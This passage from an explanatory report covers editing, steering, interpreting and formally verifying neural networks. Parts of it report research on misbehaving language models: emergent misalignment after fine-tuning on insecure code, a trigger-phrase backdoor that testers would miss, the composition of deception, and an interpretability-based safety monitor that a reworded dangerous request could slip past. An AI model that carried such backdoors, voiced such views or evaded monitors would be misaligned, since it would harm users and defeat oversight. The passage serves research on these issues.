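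The model's differences from a living fly make experiments on flies a less reliable guide to what the model's parts do. They also mean that engineers can no longer use the fly's behaviour as a ready-made specification of what the model should do. The differences don't matter in themselves to an engineer who only wants a controller for a small robot.

Trying edits is already easy. *EurekaBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can make scientific discoveries, gives the agents a worm model in which they can remove connections, change weights and observe the resulting activity. An agent could run thousands of these edits and record the side effects of each, which would show whether its predictions from the wiring improve with practice.

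## Experiments that edit trained artificial networks

Researchers can read every weight in an ordinary deep network, change any of them exactly and undo the change. If they still can't foresee the side effects, poor access is not the reason. Most editing experiments use large language models, which are convenient to study because researchers can test them with thousands of questions before and after a change.

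Some of the results may not carry over to brain-like systems. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so an edit stays as the engineer left it, whereas a brain-like network may keep learning and alter the edit. A language model's activity at each step is a list of numbers. A spiking network may carry information in the timing of its pulses, and an engineer who wanted a comparable list would have to choose how many milliseconds to count pulses over. An analogue chip may not hold a weight at exactly the value the engineer set. These differences make brain-like systems harder to edit, although sparse activity could make them easier.

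### Rewriting one association

A layer of a network can work as a memory. A pattern of activity k, called the key, arrives at a table of weights W, and the layer's output is Wk. Suppose a designer wants one particular key, k*, to give the output v* instead of its present output, Wk*. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

W(new) = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

The term v* − Wk* is the error in the output. Multiplying it by k*ᵀ gives an outer product, a table whose entry for each connection is the receiving neuron's error times the sending neuron's activity. Hebbian models of memory use the same form, with the receiving neuron's activity in place of its error. A purely Hebbian change therefore adds a new association without removing the old one.

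The edit also affects other keys. For any key k, the new output is

Wk + (v* − Wk*) (k*·k)/(k*·k*)

If k and k* have the same length, the fraction at the end is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two patterns are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal (don't overlap). A key with a cosine similarity of 0.3 receives 30 per cent of the change, and an orthogonal key receives none.

Suppose a shadow produces a braking signal of 0.8 in the car, and the engineers edit the network to reduce that signal to 0. The edit also lowers the braking signal for a pedestrian whose key has a similarity of 0.3 to the shadow's key, by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the pedestrian's signal was 0.9, it falls to 0.66, which is below the car's braking threshold of 0.7, so the car doesn't brake. The engineers can calculate this effect beforehand for every key they have recorded, but not for a pedestrian unlike any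 they have filmed.

Sparse codes reduce the problem. If each pattern activates a random fraction f of the neurons, all equally strongly, the average similarity between two patterns is about f. With 5 per cent of the neurons active, an unrelated pattern receives about 5 per cent of the change. In Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly, 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells are active, so an edit for one odour would on average affect other odours at about two thirds of its strength, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly.

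Some overlap is useful, however. A repair for shadows on wet asphalt should also work for shadows on dry asphalt, and in a perfectly separated code engineers would have to repair each kind of shadow individually. Wanted and unwanted spillover arise from the same arithmetic, so engineers can tell them apart only with a specification of what the network should do.

### Finding a fact and editing it

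In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used an update of this form to rewrite facts in GPT models. They called their method ROME, for rank-one model editing, because a single outer product is a table of rank one. After an edit, a model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when someone asked about it in different words.

To decide where to edit, they traced each fact through the network. For example, they gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the Space Needle and added noise to the words for the subject until the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". They then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring certain middle layers at the last word of the subject was most effective at recovering the answer, so they edited the weights there.

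ROME also adjusts the simple formula to protect the patterns that occur most in ordinary text. It replaces k* in the outer product with C⁻¹k*, where C records how strongly the network uses each direction of activity. Take k* = (1, 1) and two other keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the simple formula, each of the other keys receives half of the change. If the network's average squared activity is four times as large in the first direction as in the second, (1, 0) receives 20 per cent of the change and (0, 1) receives 80 per cent. The adjustment makes sense for average performance, but the side effects then fall mainly on unusual inputs, so a test on ordinary text will mostly miss them.

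In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME's success confirmed, as it seemed to, that the tracing had found where the model stores facts. They edited the same facts at different layers and found that the strength of the tracing result at a layer barely predicted how well an edit would work there. Edits often succeeded in layers where the tracing suggested that the fact was not stored. They point out that earlier researchers had commonly validated a localisation by editing the suggested place and seeing the behaviour change, without checking whether editing another place would have worked as well.

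This result is less strange given that information about the Eiffel Tower passes through many layers before the network answers, and an edit at any of them may override it. Similarly, someone can silence a car horn at the button, the wire or the horn itself, whichever of them is faulty. The result is still a problem for designers who hope that an explanation will show them where to intervene. However, editing in the right place may still cause fewer side effects, and the result applies to only one way of locating facts.

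Defining a correct edit to a fact is also hard. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its output could reasonably include the claim that visitors can see the Colosseum from the top, or that the French built the tower in Italy. Whether either claim counts as a side effect depends on what the designer wanted.

### Pushing the activity instead

Designers can also leave the weights alone and change the activity while the network runs. In activation steering, they choose a layer with activity h and add

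h(new) = h + αd

where d is a direction and α sets how hard to push. To find a direction for honesty, they might average the activity over many honest answers and subtract the average over dishonest ones. Since d can involve every neuron in the layer, steering works on mixed codes as well as separate ones. In the rotated code for nearness and brightness, for example, a designer can change nearness alone by pushing the two neurons by equal amounts in opposite directions.

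People can adjust steering by trial and switch it off, as they can with deep brain stimulation, but they can also overdo either one. If honest answers usually measure 6 along d, adding 4 corrects an answer that measures 2 but raises one that already measures 6 to 10, a level that later layers may never have received. A designer can avoid this by raising each answer only as far as 6.

Pushing activity in a straight line can also go wrong if the network arranges a concept along a curve. If a model places the twelve months around a circle, a straight line from January to July runs through the centre, where the activity matches no month. Moving around the circle instead passes through the months in between. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reproduces work of this kind from Goodfire, an American interpretability startup, and compares it with an earlier shift in neuroscience from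 studying single neurons to studying the geometry of whole populations.

Pushing a single neuron can change what a language model says it is. The *Neuron Persona Library* records what happened when researchers pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down, and asked it "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 per cent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Most pushes had neither effect, but the researchers asked only one question, so a neuron that seems harmless may still affect the model's arithmetic or French.

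### Narrow training with broad effects

Builders more often change a language model by fine-tuning it, continuing its training on a small set of new examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw it doesn't mention. Then they asked the model questions that were not about programming.

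On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the modified model's answers were misaligned. For example, it gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions, the modified model's rate was about 6 per cent. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

The flawed code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. That model gave misaligned answers mainly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have approved it.

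Asking the right questions would have revealed the original problem quickly. If 20 per cent of answers are bad, a sample of 14 has a better than 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad answer. But an engineer who has just trained a model on code has little reason to ask it about enslaving humans, and further tests of its code would not have revealed how it would answer.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning damaged alignment broadly but unevenly, and that a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. If that holds up, engineers could record the activity on a large set of questions, which takes little compute, and concentrate their tests on the ones most at risk. Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity in similar directions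 for the training examples and for unrelated questions. This looks like the spillover between overlapping keys on a larger scale, though a whole network is much more complicated than one table of weights. Changing the learning schedule did not help, as they found no strong run that fitted the training examples equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

Steering can undo part of the damage. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data. They then steered it towards honesty in two ways, using an honesty direction taken from the model before the fine-tuning.

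| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Score on a test of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Steered, first way | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| Steered, second way | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The old direction still worked after fine-tuning, so at least some of what people knew about the model's internals still applied. That is encouraging for anyone maintaining a system that keeps changing. But steering did not fully restore the original model's behavior. The steered model did better than the original on the honesty test, yet at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned. An engineer who measured only honesty would have thought the repair was a complete success.

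### Whether edits survive further learning

Even an edit that works may not survive further training. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), researchers edited facts in three older language models, then fine-tuned them on unrelated common-sense questions. This usually weakened the edits. In the worst case, the success rate of 1,000 edits made to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit fell from 93.23 to 50.45 per cent. The researchers fine-tuned that model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of all the weights, so even a light form of further training can weaken edits.

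AlphaEdit is designed to avoid side effects by confining each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use. Later training has no such restriction and can put new information in the same directions, so AlphaEdit's restriction did not protect the edits from later training.

Fine-tuning occasionally made edits more successful instead. After 1,000 edits to GPT2-XL with another method, MEMIT, full fine-tuning raised the success rate by 3.37 percentage points, because some edits that had failed began to work. This would also be an unexpected change for an engineer who had seen an edit fail in testing and planned around the failure.

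*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lose edited facts more easily during fine-tuning than facts they learned in their original training. The researchers suggest that a model meets the original facts in many different wordings and probably spreads them over several layers, while an edit usually changes only certain layers or relies on one wording. Edits lasted longer when the researchers left the edited layer unchanged and fine-tuned layers far from it.

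These experiments compare a model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show what years of continuous learning would do. In the worst case, about 54 per cent of the working edits survived. If each round of fine-tuning preserved that share, about 16 per cent would be left after three rounds. But the losses might level off once the most fragile edits were gone.

The outer-product formula gives a rough estimate of how long an edit lasts in a network with Hebbian plasticity, where every new association is another small edit. Suppose each later key has a similarity of 0.3 to the edited key, and the later changes are as large as the original edit but point in unrelated directions. After n new associations, the edited output has moved by about 0.3√n times the size of the edit, so about 11 associations move it as far as the edit did. With a similarity of 0.03, it takes about 1,100. Sparse codes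 reduce the similarity between keys, so they make an edit last much longer, but not indefinitely.

Changes that all point the same way do damage faster. A car that keeps braking for pedestrians who cast shadows repeatedly learns to brake for shadows, and with a similarity of 0.3, only four such changes would undo the repair. Engineers could switch off plasticity in the repaired connections, as the results on frozen layers suggest. But those connections would then stop learning anything useful, and the rest of the network could still learn to brake for shadows. The engineers would also have to repeat their tests at intervals based on how much the car has learned rather than how much time has passed.

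### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He had helped popularise the idea of superposition, in which networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons. He now thinks he and others misread the evidence, and that most neurons have one main meaning. If he is right, designers could find out much of what a network has learned by examining its neurons directly.

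His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper he co-wrote presented the neuron as responding to a mixture of unrelated things. He later noticed that the cat faces and car fronts share a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

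Other neurons have several meanings that grew out of one another. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. Another neuron responded mainly to "pr", but also to some coded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words with "pr" in them.

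In 2023, his project at OpenAI interpreted 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of 500 randomly sampled neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* gives his preliminary estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

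With a random sample of 500, the 70 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so sampling error is a minor worry. The definition of a neuron with a single meaning matters much more. thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't compare like with like. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose, and several of the examples still look mixed to him. Counting "iy" and "do it yourself" as one meaning reduces the number of neurons classed as mixed.

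*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a month later, sets a stricter standard. A neuron stands for "blue" if it is strongly active at the word "blue", it is nearly silent otherwise, and changing it shifts the output towards or away from blue things. The review still concludes that single neurons often respond strongly to concepts that people see as unrelated.

Cammarata has some independent support. Researchers who expect superposition often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own neurons describe its computation as sparsely as those features do. This suggests that people could skip the second network. It doesn't show that they would understand the neurons,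 since even a small number of neurons can be hard to interpret.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, lists other doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a neuron's label describes when it is active, and someone could label nearly every neuron in a network without knowing how the network combines them to plan a holiday or write a proof. There are many combinations to study, since GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

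Nanda's main objection concerns these combinations. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata replies in effect that each explained neuron makes its neighbours easier to understand, because it limits what they could be doing, as in a crossword. He also admits that how much combinations matter is an open question. The unexplained 2 per cent of poles matters too, because in a network with a million neurons it would amount to 40,000 poles, and some of those could be doing something a designer would want to know about.

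### What readable neurons have done for editing

The essay includes an edit to Qwen3-32B, which answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) ran similar experiments on smaller models to find out what such a demonstration proves. The first used questions about capital cities. Silencing 12 selected neurons cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while silencing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. This comparison could not show whether the selected neurons held knowledge about capitals. When Yavuz gave them the activity they have during questions about other capitals, the lead barely changed.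 They were almost equally active whatever the question, so they were supplying a steady background level, much as Nif does for the finch's song.

The second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity during the simpler question about the middle step. Across three models, this made the model prefer the middle step as its answer in 28 of 32 cases. Doing the same to random neurons never had this effect.

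Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest group that worked had 4, 8 or 7 neurons, depending on the model, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was unsure, occurring in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead and 4 of the 13 where it had a large one.

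Addition may explain much of this, since the neurons' separate effects roughly added up. If each of 12 neurons takes 1 unit off a lead of 2.5, any three of them will reverse the answer, and the 12 contain four separate groups of three. If the lead is 7.5, reversing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. A designer who finds a group of neurons that changes an answer may therefore have found only some of the many that push in the same direction, and calling it "the *Lion King* group" overstates its role.

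The groups had fairly specific effects. They also worked when Yavuz rephrased the question, and had much weaker effects on the other questions tested. However, part of the effect was just disruption, because copying in activity from an unrelated question also removed most of the right answer's lead. Both Goodfire's edit and these edits also turned right answers into wrong ones, which is easier than the reverse because many kinds of damage will stop a model from identifying Scar, while a repair has to produce one particular answer.

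So far nobody seems to have shown that reading neurons in Cammarata's way produces edits that have fewer side effects or last longer than those made by ROME, steering or fine-tuning. Goodfire plans to publish technical results on modern language models, which may change this.

His reading of the InceptionV1 neuron suggests how it could help. Suppose an engineer considers silencing that neuron to stop the classifier recognising cats. Under the old description, the engineer would also expect trouble with cars, but the new one adds foxes and bullet trains, which the engineer could then test even if nobody had planned to. The better description makes the side effects easier to foresee but no smaller, because the network uses the same neuron for all of these things.

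This is a problem for the more ambitious hope, described in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that builders could simply switch off the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving. Cammarata himself expects deception to consist of many smaller building blocks. Some of those blocks probably have honest uses. For example, a model has to track what its listeners believe to deceive them, but it needs the same ability to notice and correct their misunderstandings.

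## Proofs, tests and the limits set by hardware

Researchers who edit language models mostly check their edits by testing. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including untested ones, but so far this works only for some kinds of network and specification. Both methods depend on the hardware, because engineers may be unable to read or copy the exact state of an analogue device.

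### What a clean test record establishes

Passing 3,000 test scenes without a failure rules out a failure rate of one in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence, only if the tests are independent. Three thousand frames from a single drive are closer to one test than to 3,000, because a network that handles one frame will probably handle the next.

The test scenes also have to resemble those the car will encounter. Suppose one street scene in 10,000 has a pedestrian standing in a shadow. A random sample of 3,000 scenes has a 74 per cent chance of including no such scene. The car could fail to brake for every pedestrian in a shadow and still pass, and the statistical claim would be true because the overall failure rate would be only one in 10,000. Engineers who anticipate this problem can stage 3,000 scenes with pedestrians in shadows and calculate a separate bound on the failure rate in those scenes.

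Trial and error weakens the evidence too. An edit that leaves the car failing once in 1,000 scenes has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If engineers try 50 such edits, two or three will probably pass by luck, and those are the ones they will want to keep. They should therefore retest the edit they choose on fresh scenes.

### A proof about two inputs

In formal verification, a program called a verifier usually searches a range of inputs for one that breaks the specification, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the network meets the specification throughout that range.

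Suppose a warehouse cart has a tiny network that turns two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, into a braking force

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.2, because harder braking would tip the load.

The crudest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, max(0, x₁ − x₂) lies between 0 and 1. Adding x₂, which also lies between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound of 2. This exceeds 1.2, so the method can't show that the rule holds. The bound is too high because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, when the first term can reach 1 only if x₂ is 0.

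A better method tracks how each quantity depends on the inputs. When d is between −1 and 1, max(0, d) is never above the line (d + 1)/2. Replacing the first term with that line gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. This bound is tighter but still not good enough.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then y = x₁; otherwise, y = x₂. Either way, y is at most 1, so the rule holds. A verifier that stopped before splitting would have returned "unknown", which is unhelpful but not wrong.

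Suppose somebody raises the weight on the first term from 1 to 1.5. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the force is 1.5, so the rule fails, and the verifier can return that input as a counterexample. Random tests would also reveal the failure quickly, because about 6 per cent of inputs break the rule. Raising the weight only to 1.21 is harder to catch with random tests. The rule then fails for about one input in 5,000, so 3,000 random tests have a 55 per cent chance of missing the failure. The verifier finds it by checking the same two cases as before.

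### Why larger networks are harder

The verifier had to split the problem because the neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) could be either on or off. Each additional neuron like this can double the number of cases. Ten can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A neuron that stays on or off throughout the range needs no split, so tighter bounds can save a great deal of work.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that solves every NP-complete problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. But the proof concerns the worst case. Their verifier, which postponed splitting for as long as possible, proved several properties of networks with 300 neurons each. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

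Two networks that give the same output for every input can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called ReluSplitter deliberately makes verification harder by rewriting a network so that more of its neurons can be either on or off, without changing what the network computes. Because of degeneracy, designers may be able to do the opposite, by choosing or training a version of the network that is easier to verify.

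### What verifiers can handle now

Teams enter their verifiers in a yearly competition on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported 11. The table shows how many problems the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled within the time limit by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

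| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, a prototype that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The flight stays stable | 80 of 80 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to a photograph don't alter its label | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Very small changes to an image don't alter its label | 123 of 200 |

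Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. They originally took days on some of its problems or never finished, but the winning verifier in the competition now settles each one in under two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about a network. The transformers have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16, but they use attention, which is harder to bound than simple on-or-off neurons. Each VGG16 proof also covers only slight changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel.

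Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. One set of verification problems used two image classifiers trained to keep the same label when every pixel changed by up to 3 per cent of its range. The more accurate one classified about 58 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the right label despite such changes for only about 35 per cent.

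Verifiers can also be wrong. One called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the team that proposed these problems had already removed the images for which it could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" would have done just as well. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. The winner gave one wrong answer and the runner-up gave none, although the runner-up's developers had "vibe-coded" it with Claude in two months. The organisers eventually want every verifier to output a proof that other software can check, which is already standard practice among engineers who verify chips.

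Memory is a practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor to bound a network with 4,096 inputs and a single layer of 262,144 neurons. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. This allows engineers to verify wider networks, but the number of cases still doubles.

Proofs about language models are much further out of reach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten pieces. A proof covering so many texts is feasible only if some compact rule describes them.

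Engineers might instead limit how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. According to the same paper, this works badly because the limits for each layer are multiplied together. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the whole network is guaranteed only to enlarge it no more than 1,024-fold, even if the actual growth is always far smaller. Stricter limits would prevent attention from making the sharp switches between words that some tasks require.

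For now, researchers verify parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks findings about attention in the early layers of GPT-2. In the second layer, its method certified 47.9 per cent of 480 queries for very small changes in the input, compared with 0.2 per cent for a standard method.

### A specification but no explanation

Katz and colleagues assumed that people could not understand large networks, but proved properties of their behavior. For example, they proved that the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The proof neither required nor provided an explanation of what any of the 300 neurons represented. Designers can therefore verify a change to a network they can't explain, if the network is small enough and they have a specification.

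The specification was easy to write for ACAS Xu because its five inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so "far away" is a range of numbers. A car's camera produces a picture, and nobody has a formula that picks out every picture containing a pedestrian.

One set of problems in the 2026 competition gets around this with an image generator. One number sets the distance to a vehicle and four more control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close enough for every setting in a given range. The winner settled 20 of these 21 problems. But such a proof covers only pictures the generator can draw, and cameras on real streets also capture scenes it can't.

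When designers repair a network, they can use the old version as part of the specification. They run the old and new networks side by side, subtract one output from the other and ask the verifier to bound the difference. In the cart, raising the weight to 1.5 changes the braking force by

0.5 × max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The change in output is zero whenever x₁ is no larger than x₂, and never more than 0.5. The designer can therefore prove that the edit doesn't affect half of all possible inputs. But the verifier has to subtract the old network's output from the new one's before it calculates the bounds. Interval arithmetic on each network separately gives an output range of 0 to 2 for the old one and 0 to 2.5 for the new one, which shows only that the change lies between −2 and 2.5.

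This would be a good way to show that other behaviour has not changed, without having to write down everything the network should do. Any other faults in the old network would remain in the new one, which is acceptable for a small repair. The car's engineers would still have to define which inputs count as shadows, since the output is supposed to change for those inputs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the same subtraction to check sparse autoencoders and similar networks that researchers use to explain language models. They proved bounds on how much a layer and its sparse imitation can differ when synonyms replace the original words. They worked on one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model. Training the imitation with the proof in mind reduced the bound by about 90 per cent for one layer of GPT-2.

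They also found that an explanation can change even when the meaning of the text stays the same. In one example, the most active features concerned cultivating a pathogen, but after a slight rewording the most active features concerned workplace culture. A safety monitor that relied on those features would have let a dangerous request through. Even after the improved training, they could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 most active features when words were replaced with synonyms. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word for 21 per cent of the mildest rewordings.

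### Spikes and time

A spiking neuron's response depends on the voltage left over from earlier inputs, so a specification has to cover sequences of inputs. A single input that may or may not carry a pulse at each of 100 time steps has about 10³⁰ possible sequences. Instead of checking each sequence, a verifier can list the states the network can reach, where a state is a combination of voltages, recovery periods and pulses in transit. But each added neuron multiplies the number of states.

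Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, counted the reachable states for neurons that fire with a certain probability. At full detail, a single neuron had 18 states and a chain of four had 362,289. They estimate that four neurons is the longest such chain that 2 gigabytes of memory can handle. Rounding the weights to whole numbers between −3 and 3 raises the limit to about eight, and also leaving out the recovery periods raises it above ten.

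Rounding can change the behaviour the designer wants to verify. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 80 and receives a pulse with a weight of 80, so it can fire. In the rounded network the weight becomes 2 and the threshold 3, so the neuron can't fire. The opposite can also happen. Two weights of 50 fall short of a threshold of 120, but after rounding they are 2 each and the threshold is 4, so they reach it. A proof about the rounded network therefore doesn't always apply to the original when a neuron is close to its threshold.

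Some properties can be proved without listing states. Zandian Jazi and colleagues proved that a rounded neuron below its threshold will never fire once its input stops, because its voltage can only leak away.

Engineers can also divide a network into small circuits and prove what each one guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (2025) takes this approach. The method could help most in networks built from repeated, well-separated circuits, and is much less promising for a fly simulation with over 100,000 densely interconnected neurons.

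### When the network keeps learning

With plasticity, the connection strengths can change too. If ten connections can each have any whole-number weight from −3 to 3, there are about 282 million possible combinations of weights, in addition to all the possible voltages. Zandian Jazi and colleagues leave learning to future work.

The cart shows how learning can make a proof obsolete. Let w be the weight on the first term, so that

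y = w × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂

The largest possible force is then 1 or w, whichever is greater. The proof that y stays below 1.2 assumed that w was 1. If a Hebbian rule adds 0.01 to w after each successful stop, the rule about braking still holds after 20 stops but fails after the 21st, when w is 1.21. A set of 3,000 random tests would probably miss the problem.

The engineers can prevent this by capping w at 1.2 and proving that the rule holds for every w between 0 and 1.2. The proof then stays valid whatever the cart experiences. This is hard to do in a large network without preventing it from learning much. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs with activity 1 and each weight can move by 0.01, the neuron's total input can shift by 10. Most learning would produce a much smaller shift, but the proof has to cover the worst case.

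Another approach is to prove that every update to weights within a safe set leaves them within it, even if the set has a complicated shape. Weights that start in the set will then stay there. Control engineers already use this kind of argument for moving machines. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 12 problems of this type, but the systems had only two to six changing quantities, while a plastic network could have millions.

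If neither kind of proof is feasible, engineers can let a copy of the network learn, check the copy and install it as an update. This fits existing practice better than continuous learning does. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that most safety standards require manufacturers to test and recertify a system after changing it, and that machine learning may need new procedures for ongoing updates. A car that learns from every pedestrian changes too often for anyone to recertify it each time. With scheduled updates, however, the car adapts more slowly, for example to the first snow of winter.

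### Analogue hardware and mortal computation

A digital chip rounds numbers, so it does not do exactly the arithmetic that a proof assumes. The organisers of the 2026 competition found that rounding can decide whether a counterexample very close to the limit is valid. Rounding makes no difference to the original cart, because its largest force is 1 and the limit is 1.2. Analogue devices need a wider margin because their parts vary, drift and pick up noise.

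In a 2022 paper, Geoffrey Hinton described what he called mortal computation. An ordinary computer keeps the program separate from the machine, so the same weights work on any suitable machine and can outlast all of them. Hinton suggested that analogue devices could use far less energy if each one learned to use its own peculiarities. Each device's weights would then be useful only in that device and would be lost when it failed.

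Engineers could train a second device to imitate the first, as Hinton proposed, but they could not treat it as an exact copy, because different internal structures can produce the same behavior (degeneracy).

Small physical differences between chips can greatly change how a neuron behaves. The two-pulse detector has a threshold of 7 millivolts, which lets it fire when two 4-millivolt pulses arrive within 5.8 milliseconds of each other. A threshold 10 per cent too high shrinks this window to 1.6 milliseconds, while one 10 per cent too low widens it to 11.1 milliseconds. If the threshold is above 8 millivolts, the neuron never detects a pair.

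Real devices vary. In 2020 Vinay Joshi and colleagues at IBM stored an image classifier's weights in phase-change memory, which represents each weight by how well a tiny piece of material conducts electricity. This conductance is never exactly what was intended, and it drifts afterwards. The researchers had added noise during training so that the network would tolerate these errors. It classified 93.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly and, with some compensation for drift, still classified more than 93.5 per cent correctly a day later.

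So variation need not ruin a network's average performance. But two devices that are each right 93.7 per cent of the time could disagree on up to 12.6 per cent of the images, if they get different images wrong. An engineer who tests an edit on one device can't assume the edit will have the same side effects on the other.

Self-assembled materials vary even more. Rager and Webster describe networks made by putting a drop of tiny wires on a surface, so each device is wired differently. Signals enter and leave through a limited number of contacts. The junctions between the wires change as current flows, and Rager and Webster knew of no training method that relied only on controlling those changes. They expect engineers to train such a device with the help of a digital computer, which might also help people understand it.

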